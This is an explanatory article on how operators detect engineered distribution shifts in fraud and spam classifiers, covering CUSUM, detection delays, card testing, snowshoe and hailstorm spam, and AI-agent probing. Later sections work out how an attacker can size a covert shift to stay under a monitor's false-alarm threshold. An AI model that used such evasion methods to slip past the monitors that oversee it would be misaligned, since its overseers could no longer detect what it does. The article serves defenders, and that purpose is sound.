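# Detecting Engineered Distribution Breaks in Abuse and Fraud Classifiers

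## What is a distribution break, and how does a monitor notice one?

An abuse classifier is a model that scores messages, transactions, accounts or prompts and blocks those that score as harmful or fraudulent. Payment companies run such models on card purchases, email providers on incoming mail, and social networks and AI companies on what people write. Any change over time in the distribution of traffic that reaches a classifier is called drift. Much drift is harmless. For example, people shop differently in December than in February. Some drift comes from attackers, who search for inputs that the classifier wrongly allows and then send as many as they can before the operator reacts.

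A distribution break is sudden drift, where the data before and after a point in time follow different distributions. A break is engineered if an attacker causes it on purpose, to get past the classifier or to mislead the system that monitors it. Operators want to catch engineered breaks early and tell them from natural ones. How well they can do either depends first on what they can observe.

### What the operator can observe

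This section uses two example classifiers, a payment-fraud model at a card processor and a content filter on a messaging platform. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes a working fraud system whose first check must finish within a hundred milliseconds, while the payment is still going through. Blocking a genuine customer is costly, so this check lets many doubtful payments pass. A slower stage then examines completed transactions against the card's history, and a limited number of human investigators work through its alerts. The system blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and took a week to ten days to block the large majority. Some frauds surface only when the cardholder complains weeks later.

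The content filter works in much the same way. The model scores each incoming message, and the platform blocks it if the score is too high. Both operators have the inputs, the scores, the block rate and the accounts behind the traffic almost at once, but not the label, which is the verdict on whether an item was abusive. On the messaging platform, that verdict comes from a reviewer or a user's report. In payments, it comes from investigators or, much later, from customers who dispute a charge. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes systems that train a separate model on each of these two payment sources. The wait for a label depends on the business. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives several days for most card transactions and months to years for insurance claims.

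The model's decisions also affect which labels are missing. A blocked payment never goes through, so no customer disputes it, and the operator may never learn whether the block was right. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from simple delay. If the delay is independent of both the model's decision and the label, accuracy measured on the labelled cases is only out of date. If the model's decisions determine which labels arrive, the measurement is biased, and waiting longer does not fix it. Several well-known drift detectors track a model's error rate, so they have both problems. To notice an attack within hours, an operator has to use inputs and scores instead.

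### Three kinds of drift

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, defines drift as a change in P(X, y), the joint distribution of inputs X and labels y. This distribution is the product of P(X), how common each input is, and P(y | X), how likely an input of that kind is to be abusive, and either factor can change. Other reviews, including *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024), also count changes in P(y), the overall share of each label, as a source of drift.

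- **A change in the inputs, P(X).** A holiday sale brings larger purchases at odd hours. Any given purchase is as likely to be fraudulent as before, but the mix is new.
- **A change in the share of abuse, P(y).** Criminals obtain a batch of stolen card numbers, and fraud rises from one payment in a thousand to five. The individual frauds look like last month's.
- **A change in what counts as abuse, P(y | X).** Drug sellers adopt an innocent phrase as a code word. Messages that the content filter rightly allowed last week are now advertisements.

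The terminology is inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates the synonyms and lists "concept shift" both for a change in P(y | X) and for any sudden drift. The kinds of drift also overlap in practice. If fraud becomes five times as common but each fraud looks the same as before, inputs typical of fraud become more common, and a payment with those inputs is more likely to be fraudulent than it was.

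*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) collects evidence that a monitor without labels can detect only changes in P(X), the distribution of inputs. If the code word spreads among people who were already using the phrase at the same rate, the traffic doesn't change and no label-free detector can react. An attacker who needs volume is easier to detect, because the volume itself changes the inputs.

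Drift also varies in speed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) treats drift as abrupt when the process that generates the data changes within a single time step. In incremental drift, the process shifts slightly at every step, and in gradual drift, the old and new processes run side by side for a while. Fraud can take any of these forms, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses changing card-fraud patterns as its example of incremental drift. Whether a change is sudden depends partly on the length of the time step. For example, an attack that builds up over twenty minutes looks like a ramp when plotted every minute but a break when plotted daily.

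### Comparing two windows

A change detector is a statistical procedure that raises an alarm when a data stream stops following its earlier distribution. Most detectors in machine learning compare two stretches of data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) reduces them to one short algorithm. It takes a reference window and a current window, tests whether both samples could come from the same distribution, raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a threshold, and repeats as data arrive. The current window normally has a fixed length and slides forward. The reference window can stay fixed, grow to include all past data, or slide along behind the current one.

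A fixed reference becomes outdated, and after a year every ordinary day differs from it. A sliding reference stays current, but once a break has lasted long enough to fill both windows, the difference between them disappears and the new state is treated as normal. Both schemes therefore miss some changes, which an attacker can exploit.

*Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes a detector of this type, built at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai for payment models whose labels arrive weeks late. The detector uses only the model's scores. Its current window holds about half a day's worth of transactions, and its reference window holds the three days' worth before that. It makes a histogram of the scores in each window and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, a distance that is zero when the histograms are identical and greatest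 when they don't overlap. It raises an alarm when this distance reaches the top few percent of its usual range.

In preliminary tests, Pinto and colleagues found that very short windows gave a noisy signal and more false alarms, while very long ones hid small changes. Daily and weekly rhythms can also cause false alarms, since a detector that compares night with afternoon will raise one every day. Pinto and colleagues suggest building the reference from the same hours on previous days. Hinder and colleagues show the effect of these rhythms when looking for a leak in pressure data from a water network. One-day windows picked out the weekends, while one-week windows picked out mainly the leak.

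### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The other basic family of methods keeps a running total. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to factory quality control. Shewhart's control chart used only the latest measurement and raised an alarm when it fell outside set limits. A small fault can persist for a long time without pushing any single measurement past a limit. In 1954 Page proposed accumulating evidence across measurements, in a procedure now called CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

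CUSUM needs two distributions: f₀, which describes the data before the change, and f₁, which describes them after it. Each observation x contributes its log-likelihood ratio, log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), a number above zero if x is more probable under f₁ and below zero if x is more probable under f₀. The total S starts at zero and follows the rule

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ))).

The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. On unchanged data, the contributions to S are negative on average, so S keeps falling back to zero. After the change, they are positive on average, so S climbs.

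The reset at zero makes the procedure fast. If each ordinary step subtracts 0.5 on average, then after a thousand quiet steps the total without a reset would be near −500, and a real change would have to raise it by about 500 before it showed. With the reset, the total is never below zero when a change begins.

For example, the operator of the payment model records the average fraud score of each hour's payments, rescaled so that ordinary hours have mean 0 and variance 1. An attack moves the mean to 1 and leaves the variance unchanged. If both distributions are normal, the log-likelihood ratio for an hourly average x is x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2, which simplifies to x − 0.5. The threshold is 5, and S is zero when the attack begins.

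| Hour after the change | Score x | Added to S (x − 0.5) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes in the fifth hour. A Shewhart chart would not have raised one, because no single score reaches 3, its customary limit. The operator was also somewhat lucky, since these five scores average 1.6 and the attack's true mean is 1.

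One doubtful assumption in the example is that an attack raises the average score. If the classifier fails to recognise an attack, the attack's payments get low scores, and a large number of them lowers the average. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a course at the University of the Aegean, calculates that an upward CUSUM chart that would give a false alarm every 200 steps on unchanged data takes about 970 steps to react to a downward shift. Operators can run a second total for downward shifts, but this doubles the number of false alarms.

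The other assumption is that the operator knows f₁, but nobody knows in advance how the next attack will change the scores. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version that re-estimates f₁ at every step from the data so far. This version can't use the simple recursion and must store past observations, although storing only a recent window of them works nearly as well when false alarms are rare.

### The price of a faster alarm

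A good change detector has a long false-alarm time, which is the average time it runs on unchanged data before raising an alarm by mistake, and a short detection delay, which is the time between a change and the alarm. Raising the threshold lengthens both. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to spot by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but it also raises a false alarm at observation 112.

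The averages for the fraud example come from tables by SAS, a statistics software company. The third column converts steps into days, at one step per hour.

| Threshold | False-alarm time (steps) | In days | Detection delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 14 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 39 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 106 | 12.4 |

Raising the threshold by one nearly triples the false-alarm time but adds only two hours of delay. This trade-off is favorable because, when false alarms are rare, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the false-alarm time, divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀, which measures how easily the two distributions can be distinguished from data. In the example the divergence is 0.5. Weaker changes have a smaller divergence and take longer to detect. At threshold 5, a shift of 0.5 instead of 1 takes 38 hours. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove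 in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that an attacker who knows the false-alarm time can choose a change small enough that the trade-off is no longer favorable.

When f₀ and f₁ are known and the observations are independent, no procedure can escape the trade-off. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no procedure has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change. Lorden therefore proposed in 1971 to judge detectors by their worst-case delay, and Moustakides later proved CUSUM exactly optimal by that standard. The standard suits security because, according to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Lorden's worst case is also the delay that results when an adversary watches the same data and picks the moment of change.

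*Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) gives the usual procedure, in which an operator decides how often a false alarm is tolerable, sets the threshold to match, and sees what detection delay results. The trade-off can be poor for a payment company that runs a separate CUSUM for each of a hundred countries and merchant types. If the streams are independent, a threshold of 5 now yields a false alarm in some stream about every nine hours, which is less than the ten hours it takes to detect a real attack on any one of them.

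Hourly values in real streams are rarely independent, either. One busy hour tends to follow another, and CUSUM adds up the repetition as if it were new evidence. Bourazas shows that in a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 steps, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring observations shortens that interval to 38 steps. The standard remedy is to predict each value from the preceding ones and run CUSUM on the prediction errors, which works as long as the model of ordinary traffic is right.

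### An alarm does not name its cause

A genuine alarm means that the distribution of scores has changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. Pinto and colleagues list three events that could cause such a change at a payment company: a popular item goes on sale, fraudsters attack, or a software interface changes and some data fields stop arriving. A sale requires a more lenient model, because the classifier is now stopping honest customers. An attack requires a stricter one, and missing fields require an engineer to fix the problem. Confusing a sale with an attack makes things worse. For example, relaxing the model during an attack lets more fraud through.

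The Feedzai system trains a second model to distinguish the current window from the reference window, then reports which features contributed most to separating them. Experts who reviewed 100 of these reports found that the system detected anomalous events that were useful to them. From such a report, an analyst can learn that the new payments are small, come from one country and go to one merchant. A sale could produce that pattern, and so could a fraud ring trying to make its payments look like a sale. The detector shows that something changed and roughly when, but analysts need other evidence to determine who changed it and why. The labels that would answer those questions may take a week to arrive.

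## Why would an attacker probe first and then jump?

An attacker who wants to profit from a classifier's mistakes has to find some first. Sending thousands of fraudulent payments blind is risky, since the attacker may lose a stolen card each time the classifier blocks one. Many attackers therefore begin by probing, sending a few inputs to learn what the classifier blocks. Once they find a gap, speed matters, because the operator will close it after discovering the fraud. This favours a jump, an attack that moves immediately to high volume or to a new kind of payload.

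### Exploration and exploitation

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, call the search for a gap "exploration" and the attack that uses it "exploitation". Their attacker knows nothing about the classifier's inner workings but, like any customer, can submit an input and see whether it passes.

They simulate such an attack with an algorithm called Anchor Points. The attacker starts from a seed input and searches the space around it step by step, submitting each variation. The variations that the classifier allows become anchor points. The attacker then takes weighted averages of these points, adds a small change to each result for variety, and submits the whole set. For example, if a payment model has allowed test payments of $60 at 2 p.m. and $100 at 6 p.m., the attacker might send many payments of about $80 at about 4 p.m. The attacker assumes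 that inputs between two allowed inputs will also pass. This assumption can fail if the decision boundary, which separates allowed inputs from blocked ones, bends between the two points.

Each answer from the classifier gives the attacker at most one bit of information, but a careful search needs few answers. Suppose a model blocks every payment above some unknown limit below $1,024. An attacker who starts at $512 and halves the remaining range with each probe finds the limit to within a dollar in ten probes. Real searches take longer because the boundaries depend on many features and a payment can fail for unrelated reasons, such as an empty account.

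The attacker's knowledge applies only to the classifier now in use. Sethi and Kantardzic stress that a different classifier would have led the same attacker to different inputs. After an update, the new classifier may block the old anchor points, and the attacker then has to explore again. The attacker can explore slowly as long as the probes are too few to notice. Exploitation at a profitable volume is harder to hide, so the attacker has to collect the profit before the next update. The attacker could instead ramp up slowly, keeping each step below the monitor's threshold. Whether that earns more depends on the monitor.

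### How long the attacker has

The attacker's window lasts from the first high-volume input until the operator has a working countermeasure in place. It consists of the detection delay, followed by the response lag, which is the time between the alarm and the countermeasure. If the countermeasure is a retrained classifier, the operator must collect labels for the new attack, train on them, and deploy the result.

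Labels are often the slowest part. In the payment system that Nguyen and colleagues studied, investigators took from a few minutes to several days to check an alert, depending on how risky it looked. The system took a week to ten days to block most compromised cards, and most academic studies assume the same delay, including a 2014 study by Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. That leaves plenty of time to use a stolen card. Within a day of the first fraud, more than 90% of the compromised cards had at least one further transaction, and about 66% had four. Some of these were the cardholder's own purchases, but many came almost immediately, which fits the experts' intuition that fraudsters use a card repeatedly within a short time to get the most out of it.

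Retraining follows its own schedule. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes a design that retrains a classifier every day on a sliding window of recently labelled transactions. A bank usually has its latest labels at night, but other companies may wait longer. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses adjustable weights to combine a model trained on investigators' reports with one trained on delayed labels, which can help the system react faster.

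Investigators report only on transactions that raised an alert. An attacker who has probed well and found inputs that score as safe will raise few alerts, so the model trained on investigators' reports learns little about the attack. The operator then has to wait for customers to complain. One remedy is to check a random sample of allowed transactions as well, which *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* calls stochastic auditing, but this uses up investigators' time on payments that are nearly all legitimate.

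Deployment also takes time, because a hasty block can stop honest customers. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes an "extensive impact review and analysis" that Visa carries out before it blocks any card-guessing attack. The review covers the effects on clients and aims to minimize disruption to legitimate activity.

The table below adds up the stages for the fraud example from the previous section. The detection delay is the ten-hour average for CUSUM at a threshold of 5. The other figures are invented and are short compared with the delays Nguyen and colleagues measured.

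| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | 10 |
| Collecting labels | 24 |
| Retraining | 12 |
| Review and deployment | 6 |
| Total window | 52 |

If the attack earns $1,000 an hour, the attacker makes $52,000 during the window. A monitor that detected the attack twice as fast would save only $5,000 of that, because the response lag would stay the same. The operator could save more by writing a blocking rule by hand, without waiting for labels, but would risk blocking honest customers.

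Sethi and Kantardzic point out that most research on attacks against classifiers tries to make evasion harder, so it focuses on the time before an attack succeeds. They plot a classifier's performance as a curve that drops when the attack begins and rises as the defender recovers. In the worst case, retraining does not restore performance. An attacker who has learned enough about legitimate traffic can copy it so closely that no classifier using the existing features can separate the two, which earlier work by Kantchelian and colleagues called data nullification. The operator then has to find new features through slow manual analysis. Extra probing can therefore delay the defender's recovery as well as help the attacker get in. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that a defender should try to prevent data nullification even if doing so makes evasion slightly easier.

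### Snowshoe and hailstorm spam

Some spammers try to send their messages before filters are updated. Dohrmann, Rodriguez and Schultz, researchers at the network company Cisco, compare two ways of sending spam from many IP addresses, the numeric addresses of machines on the internet. In a snowshoe campaign, each address sends only a little, as a snowshoe spreads a person's weight, to avoid detection by filters based on volume or reputation. In a hailstorm campaign, the addresses send a very large volume in a short burst.

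The researchers measured the campaigns through DNS queries, which computers use to find the address behind a domain name. Mail servers make many of these queries when spam arrives, so the number of queries roughly tracks the amount of mail. The domain in their snowshoe example never received more than 35 queries an hour. Queries for the hailstorm domain jumped from practically none to over 75,000 an hour, then fell back to nothing. Some hailstorm attacks ended at about the time the fastest traditional defences could update.

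The 75,000 figure comes from an unusually large campaign. In a sample of 475 hailstorm domains, the average peak was 9,332 queries an hour, still more than 250 times the snowshoe example. Even a domain that peaked at 106,590 queries an hour reached only about 4% of the mail servers in the data, and one that peaked at 8,049 reached 0.4%. Some campaigns sold diet products, while others carried malware, including a banking Trojan in a message that posed as a complaint from Britain's company registry.

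According to Schultz (2016), some spammers sent as much as they could before filters caught up. Filters catch indiscriminate high-volume spam very quickly, but none can stop a well-designed campaign before it starts, and the gap before coverage arrives may last seconds or even minutes. On 12 September 2016, high-volume campaigns made up almost two-thirds of the day's spam.

Schultz attributes much of that year's increase to Necurs, a network of infected computers. An infected machine might send spam for two or three days and then stop for two or three weeks, so security staff could easily conclude that someone had cleaned it. The operators used up each campaign within minutes but preserved the machines, which they could still use after filters began blocking that campaign.

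All of this evidence dates from 2016 and comes from a company that sells email security, so it illustrates the incentive better than it describes today's spam. It also covers only the jump, since neither account reports that the spammers tested the filters beforehand. They may have relied on fresh domains and volume alone. Snowshoe spam existed alongside hailstorm spam, so speed was not the best choice for every spammer.

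### Testing cards before using them

Payment fraudsters often probe first and then jump. Visa (2025) distinguishes two forms of probing. In enumeration, criminals use automated online purchases to guess valid combinations of card number, expiry date and security code. In account testing, they make one or two small purchases to check that an account is active, and then take it over or sell it. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, enumeration costs $1.1 billion a year in fraud losses.

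Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes criminals who probe first and then jump. They run scripts that test thousands of card numbers through the systems online merchants use to store customers' cards. They spread the tests over many merchants, so each merchant sees too few to reach its own limit. When a number proves valid, they make large purchases with it at fraudulent merchants outside the country that issued the card. Visa calls this combination of slow collection and fast spending a "dual-speed" strategy.

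The time between testing and fraud varies widely. In Visa's data, enumerated accounts have 22 times the fraud rate of regular accounts. Among the enumerated accounts that later had fraud, 33% had it within five days of the approved test transaction, and the rest took longer. The Paypers reports this as a third of all enumerated accounts, which is a much stronger claim because many of those accounts may never have fraud.

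Some criminals wait far longer. When Visa analysed card data from two underground shops, BidenCash and B1ack's Stash, it linked 85–93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration attacks at least twelve months earlier. According to Visa, criminals let stolen accounts age until victims and banks stop watching closely. They can wait because a card number usually stays valid until the card expires or the bank cancels it. A gap in a classifier, by contrast, may close at the next update.

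A successful test purchase shows mainly that the card works. It also shows that the fraud controls allowed one small payment, but not that they would allow a large one. Visa's figures are therefore good evidence that criminals test cards before spending, but weaker evidence that they map a classifier's decision boundary.

A case in NuData Security's *Mitigating sophisticated attacks* comes closer to that kind of mapping. The security vendor describes a six-day attack on a retailer's login page. For the first day or two, the attackers sent a small number of login attempts, using scripts that imitated human mouse movements and pauses between keystrokes. These attempts fooled the retailer's existing bot filter, though NuData says its own product blocked 99.8% of them. The attackers then gave the scripts a more natural typing rhythm and spread the attempts over 18,500 IP addresses, a number they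 later doubled. NuData counted two million fraudulent login attempts in the last 48 hours and says it blocked them all.

The company was advertising its product, and nobody outside it has confirmed the numbers. The sequence is still informative because the attackers changed their scripts after the defence had blocked them. They also kept the rate from each address low while the total grew, so the jump would have been visible when monitoring the whole site but not when monitoring individual addresses.

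### When to use something that won't last

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, give a mathematical account of the decision to wait or attack. They had states and secret software flaws in mind, but the model applies to anything that an attacker can lose by using it. They call such a thing a resource and describe it with two probabilities:

- **Stealth (S)** is the probability that the resource still works in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
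- **Persistence (P)** is the probability that it still works in the next period if the attacker does not use it now.

In each period, the attacker sees the current stakes, meaning how much an attack would gain at that moment. Future stakes are unknown, but the attacker knows how likely each level is. The policy is to attack whenever the stakes reach a threshold T. Let p be the probability that they do, G the average gain when they do, and w the discount rate, which makes later gains worth less than present ones. The value V of the resource is then

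V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV.

The left-hand term in the sum covers periods when the attacker strikes, collects G and keeps the resource with probability S. The other term covers periods of waiting, when there is no gain and the resource survives with probability P. Solving for V gives

V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S)).

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the formula with stakes set by the roll of a die. The table shows their results for a persistence of 0.8, a stealth of 0.4 and a discount rate of 0.9.

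| Attack on a roll of at least | Probability p | Average gain G | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 2.94 |

The best policy here is to wait on rolls of 1 and 2 and attack on anything higher. If stealth rises to 0.8, attacking adds no extra risk of losing the resource, so the attacker should attack on every roll. The attacker should also attack on every roll if persistence falls to 0.1 and stealth is 0.05, because the resource will probably be gone by the next roll. Waiting pays when a resource is likely to last if unused, is easily lost through use, and may someday be usable when the stakes are very high.

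The stakes may hardly vary for criminals. Axelrod and Iliev give stolen credit card information as an example of constant stakes and conclude that whoever holds it should use it as soon as possible and for as long as possible. This is because when every attack gains the same amount, waiting only delays the gains and leaves the attacker with a resource that is at best unchanged.

A gap in an abuse classifier fits this argument well. Its persistence is low if the operator retrains every night, since even an unused gap may disappear by morning. Its stealth is low if a large attack attracts attention. Low stealth alone could justify waiting for higher stakes, but low persistence and steady stakes both favour attacking now. Schultz's spammers had minutes at most, whereas Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks that use a previously unknown software flaw.

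The aged card numbers fit the model less well. If stolen cards had constant stakes and fixed stealth, nobody should keep them for a year. Visa's explanation is that an old number is less likely to attract attention than a fresh one, which would mean that stealth grows while the criminal waits. The model can't represent this because it holds stealth fixed.

The model also doesn't let the attacker choose how much to send. In each period the attacker either uses the resource or doesn't, so the model explains why an attack should come soon but not why it should be large. Few attackers or defenders could put a number on stealth or persistence, and Axelrod and Iliev leave open how to estimate them for a particular target. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin propose an alternative model with fewer hard-to-measure quantities and, under simplifying assumptions, prove rules of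 thumb for when to attack.

### Cheaper probing with AI agents

Probing used to require either a person's time or a script that someone had to rewrite whenever the defence changed. AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal on their own, can now do much of this work. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC blamed attack software originally built for security testing, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools had made attackers faster and more persistent while lowering their costs, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The report covers cyberattacks on organisations in general and gives no figures for attacks on fraud or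 spam classifiers.

Cheaper probes make short-lived gaps worth finding. Suppose an attacker needs 2,000 probes to find a gap and then earns $500 an hour until it closes. At $1 a probe, the search costs $2,000, and the attack is profitable only if the gap stays open for more than four hours. At ten cents a probe, the search costs $200, and the gap needs to stay open for just over 24 minutes. An operator who takes two hours to close the gap makes the attack unprofitable at $1 a probe but not at ten cents.

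AI agents reduce the work of designing probes, reading the results and trying again. American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026) quotes a Visa executive, Jabarra, who says fraudsters can now "test, adapt and refine tactics in near real time." Jabarra adds that more people are now capable of sophisticated fraud. An attacker still needs accounts, card numbers and IP addresses, and loses some of them when the defender blocks the probes.

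If more attackers searched for the same gaps, each would also have less time to wait before using one. Axelrod and Iliev argued that in the market for software flaws, more searching makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw and sell it to the target, which can then fix it. This lowers the flaw's persistence, so its owner uses it sooner. The same should hold for gaps in a classifier, where one careless attacker can alert the operator to a gap that several others were saving.

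Visa's figures suggest that more probing has not yet led to more successful fraud of this kind. According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), losses from enumeration were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, although the company blocked 13% more distinct enumeration attacks. In the first half of 2026, worldwide enumeration volume rose 35% from a year earlier, while losses from it fell 21.4% (Visa, 2026). Visa credits the fall in losses to its blocking three times as many enumeration transactions as in the previous half-year. It also reports that criminals use AI agents to test payment controls, but it does not separate their probes from those of ordinary scripts, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase is due to AI.

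## When does a jump pay more than a slow ramp?

A fraudster who knows which payments will pass must also decide how many to send, a choice that Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out. Sending more payments earns more per hour but triggers an alarm sooner. Change-detection theory can quantify this tradeoff. Medium-sized attacks earn the least, and whether a jump or a slow ramp earns the most depends largely on the response lag.

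### How quickly CUSUM detects a fixed change

CUSUM's worst-case delay, the shortest of any detector with the same false-alarm time γ, follows a formula that Lorden derived for large γ:

delay ≈ log γ / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In plain words, D is the amount of evidence that one observation adds to CUSUM's running total, on average, once the change has happened. The threshold has to be about log γ to keep false alarms γ steps apart, so the total needs about log γ / D observations to reach it.

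For normally distributed data whose mean shifts by μ standard deviations, D is μ²/2. A shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 per observation to the CUSUM total, and a shift of a tenth adds only 0.005. If γ is 10,000 steps, log γ is 9.2, and CUSUM detects the larger shift in about 18 steps. Xie and colleagues explain that CUSUM's worst case is a change that begins when the total is zero. The total is usually near zero on unchanged data, so an attacker gets close to the worst-case delay without timing the start.

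Making an attack smaller can raise its total profit, but only up to a point. D scales with the square of the shift, so an attack half as large takes four times as long to detect. If the attacker's income is proportional to the shift, the smaller attack earns half as much per step for four times as long, which doubles the total. This calculation fails for very weak attacks because Lorden's formula is derived for a fixed D as γ grows. If the formula gives a delay of 50,000 steps, for example, a monitor with a false-alarm time of 10,000 steps will raise an alarm by chance long before that.

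### When the attacker knows the false-alarm time

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, calculate what happens when the attacker knows γ and chooses the shift to suit it. Their monitor watches a continuous signal that consists of pure noise, modelled as Brownian motion, until the attack adds a constant drift μ. One unit of μ equals one standard deviation of a single step's noise. The monitor knows μ and runs CUSUM with a threshold h. Exact formulas exist for this case:

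γ = (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)(h − 1 + e⁻ʰ)

For a given γ, the operator must choose h to satisfy the upper equation, which rearranges to eʰ − h − 1 = γμ²/2. The threshold and the ratio of the delay to γ therefore depend only on the product γμ². When this product is large, eʰ dominates the left-hand side, so h is roughly the logarithm of the product and the delay is far below γ. When the product is close to zero, h is also close to zero and both brackets are approximately h²/2, so the delay and the false-alarm time are nearly equal.

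| Shift μ | Threshold h | Delay | Damage (μ × delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger than 1/√γ | About log(γμ²) | About (2/μ²) log(γμ²) | About (2/μ) log(γμ²) |
| Equal to 1/√γ | 0.86 | 0.56γ | 0.56√γ |
| Much smaller than 1/√γ | Close to 0 | Close to γ | Close to μγ |

Ramtin and colleagues call an attack covert if its delay grows in proportion to γ, as it does in the lower two rows. For example, if γ is 10,000 and the attacker chooses a shift of 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm after about 5,600 steps on average, compared with 10,000 steps when there is no attack. Even an operator who investigates every alarm will find it hard to tell real alarms from false ones.

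Damage is greatest at an intermediate shift size. It rises as the shift gets smaller in the top row of the table, but falls in the bottom row, where the delay is already nearly as long as it can be and a smaller shift only reduces the attacker's gain per step. Solving the two formulas numerically puts the maximum at a shift of about 3.3/√γ, with damage of about 0.77√γ. No detector with false-alarm time γ has a shorter worst-case delay than a CUSUM that knows the shift, so an attacker can expect at least this much damage, in the worst case, against any such detector.

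The square root comes from averaging. The average of n noisy observations has an error of about 1/√n, so a shift much smaller than that can't be distinguished from noise. Over γ steps, an attacker can therefore hide a shift of about 1/√γ per step, or √γ in total. In *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, Lo and Bloch (2026) find a similar square-root law with the roles reversed, where a legitimate party probes a system for a change and tries to hide the probing from an adversary.

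The exact formulas no longer hold for real monitors, which receive separate observations such as hourly averages. The total usually passes the threshold by some amount, called the overshoot, which affects both the delay and the false-alarm time. Ramtin and colleagues (2026) prove that the overshoot vanishes as γ grows and the attack's distribution approaches the ordinary one, if single observations become weak enough as evidence. Textbook approximations that ignore the overshoot then become exact in the limit. If γD stays bounded, the attack is covert and the delay reaches its largest order of magnitude.

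The paper checks the conditions for two kinds of data. For normally distributed data, the attacker can change the mean, the variance or both, as long as neither changes by more than the order of 1/√γ. For exponentially distributed data, which often describe the time between events, the same limit applies to the relative change in the rate. An attacker could apply the exponential result by sending slightly more traffic than usual, and the paper cites such volume-based attacks as a reason for studying changes in the mean.

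Attackers who control some of the monitor's data can also break the logarithmic guarantee without keeping their attack small. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) considers a CUSUM that combines reports from several sensors. A single compromised sensor can make its detection delay grow linearly with the false-alarm time.

### Adding the response lag

These papers count damage only until the alarm, but in practice an attack continues until the operator has a countermeasure. The table below illustrates this by adding a response lag to the Brownian formulas. It uses a false-alarm time of 10,000 steps and an invented lag of 20 steps, during which the attack continues at the same rate. Damage is in the same units as μ, added up over time.

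| Shift μ | Delay (steps) | Damage before the alarm | Damage during the lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,636 | 56.4 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| 0.033 | 2,328 | 76.8 | 0.7 | 77.5 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 60.5 | 2 | 62.5 |
| 0.3 | 114 | 34.2 | 6 | 40.2 |
| 0.7 | 28 | 19.5 | 14 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 15 | 15.0 | 20 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 40 | 48.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 100 | 104.3 |

Among attacks of noticeable size, those with a shift of about 0.7 are the least profitable. This shift is large enough for the monitor to detect within 28 steps but too small to earn much in the 20 steps that follow. An attacker earns more from a much smaller shift, as snowshoe spammers do, or a much larger one, as hailstorm spammers do. At a shift of 5, almost all the damage comes after the alarm, so a faster detector would hardly help.

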